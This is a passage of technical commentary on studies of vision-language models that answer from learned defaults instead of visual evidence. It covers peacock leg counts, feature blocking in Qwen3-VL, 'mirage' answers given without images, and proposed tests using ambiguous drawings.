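Wang and colleagues interpret this as a strong default overriding the model's visual evidence. But the examples also change the prior that the model should use. Suppose that only 1 peacock in 1,000 has three legs, and that the visual evidence favours three legs over two by 200 to 1. The probability of three legs is then 17%, so "2" is a reasonable answer. Where possible, half of the examples showed unusual cases. If the model infers that half of the test images are unusual too, the same evidence gives three legs a probability of 99.5%. On this account,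 the model was already using the evidence without the examples, and the examples changed its prior. Testing with examples of only ordinary animals would help to decide between the two accounts, because such examples demonstrate counting without suggesting that unusual animals are common.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no examples. Wang and colleagues identified the parts of the model's image representation that stood for the typical object, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. In Qwen3-VL 32B, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points on leg counts and 15.0 points on colours. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts did less well. The model therefore had useful evidence about the legs, but recognising the animal biased its answer toward the usual number.

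Examples did not make up for a missing ability. When models counted between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task that involves no default about animals, examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others, such as 10 and 15. An improvement with examples is therefore good evidence that a model already had the ability, but a lack of improvement is harder to interpret because the examples may have been unhelpful.

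### Defaults about words and defaults about scenes

No-image tests are limited mainly because they mix defaults about language with defaults about scenes. If a model is asked where the light in a picture comes from but is given no image, it might well answer "from above" because that is what people write. That answer would not show how the model interprets a shaded disc. In the search task with such discs, a no-image run would mainly be useful for measuring response habits, such as a preference for one quarter of the picture.

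Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirage behaviour has two forms: the model either answers from the text alone, or builds a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. As evidence, they measure how much the question changes the probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt that asks only "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the question multiplied this probability by a geometric average of about 3.3 on a set of college-level questions and 0.66 on the radiology questions. The radiology questions didn't help the model find the correct answer, yet it often gave the same answer with and without the scan.

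A false internal image could explain this, but so could a habit of answering "yes" or "no", since many of the radiology questions are yes-or-no questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require directly changing the model's internal activity.

Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that language plays a part. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on written descriptions of unusual scenes, without images, and its PAR fell from 42.7% to 35.1%. PAR fell by 3 to 8 points in six other models. Training on text alone can therefore change how readily a model departs from its default when given an image. A control trained on the same amount of text about ordinary scenes would show whether the unusual content caused the drop.

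Ambiguous drawings such as the duck–rabbit, which people can see as either animal, could help separate the two kinds of default. Suppose a model calls the drawing a rabbit 70% of the time. If it also chooses "rabbit" over "duck" 70% of the time with no image, a preference for the word is enough to explain the result. If it chooses the two words equally often without the image, the preference must depend on the drawing. As with the dress, a newly made drawing would be a safer test than the famous one.
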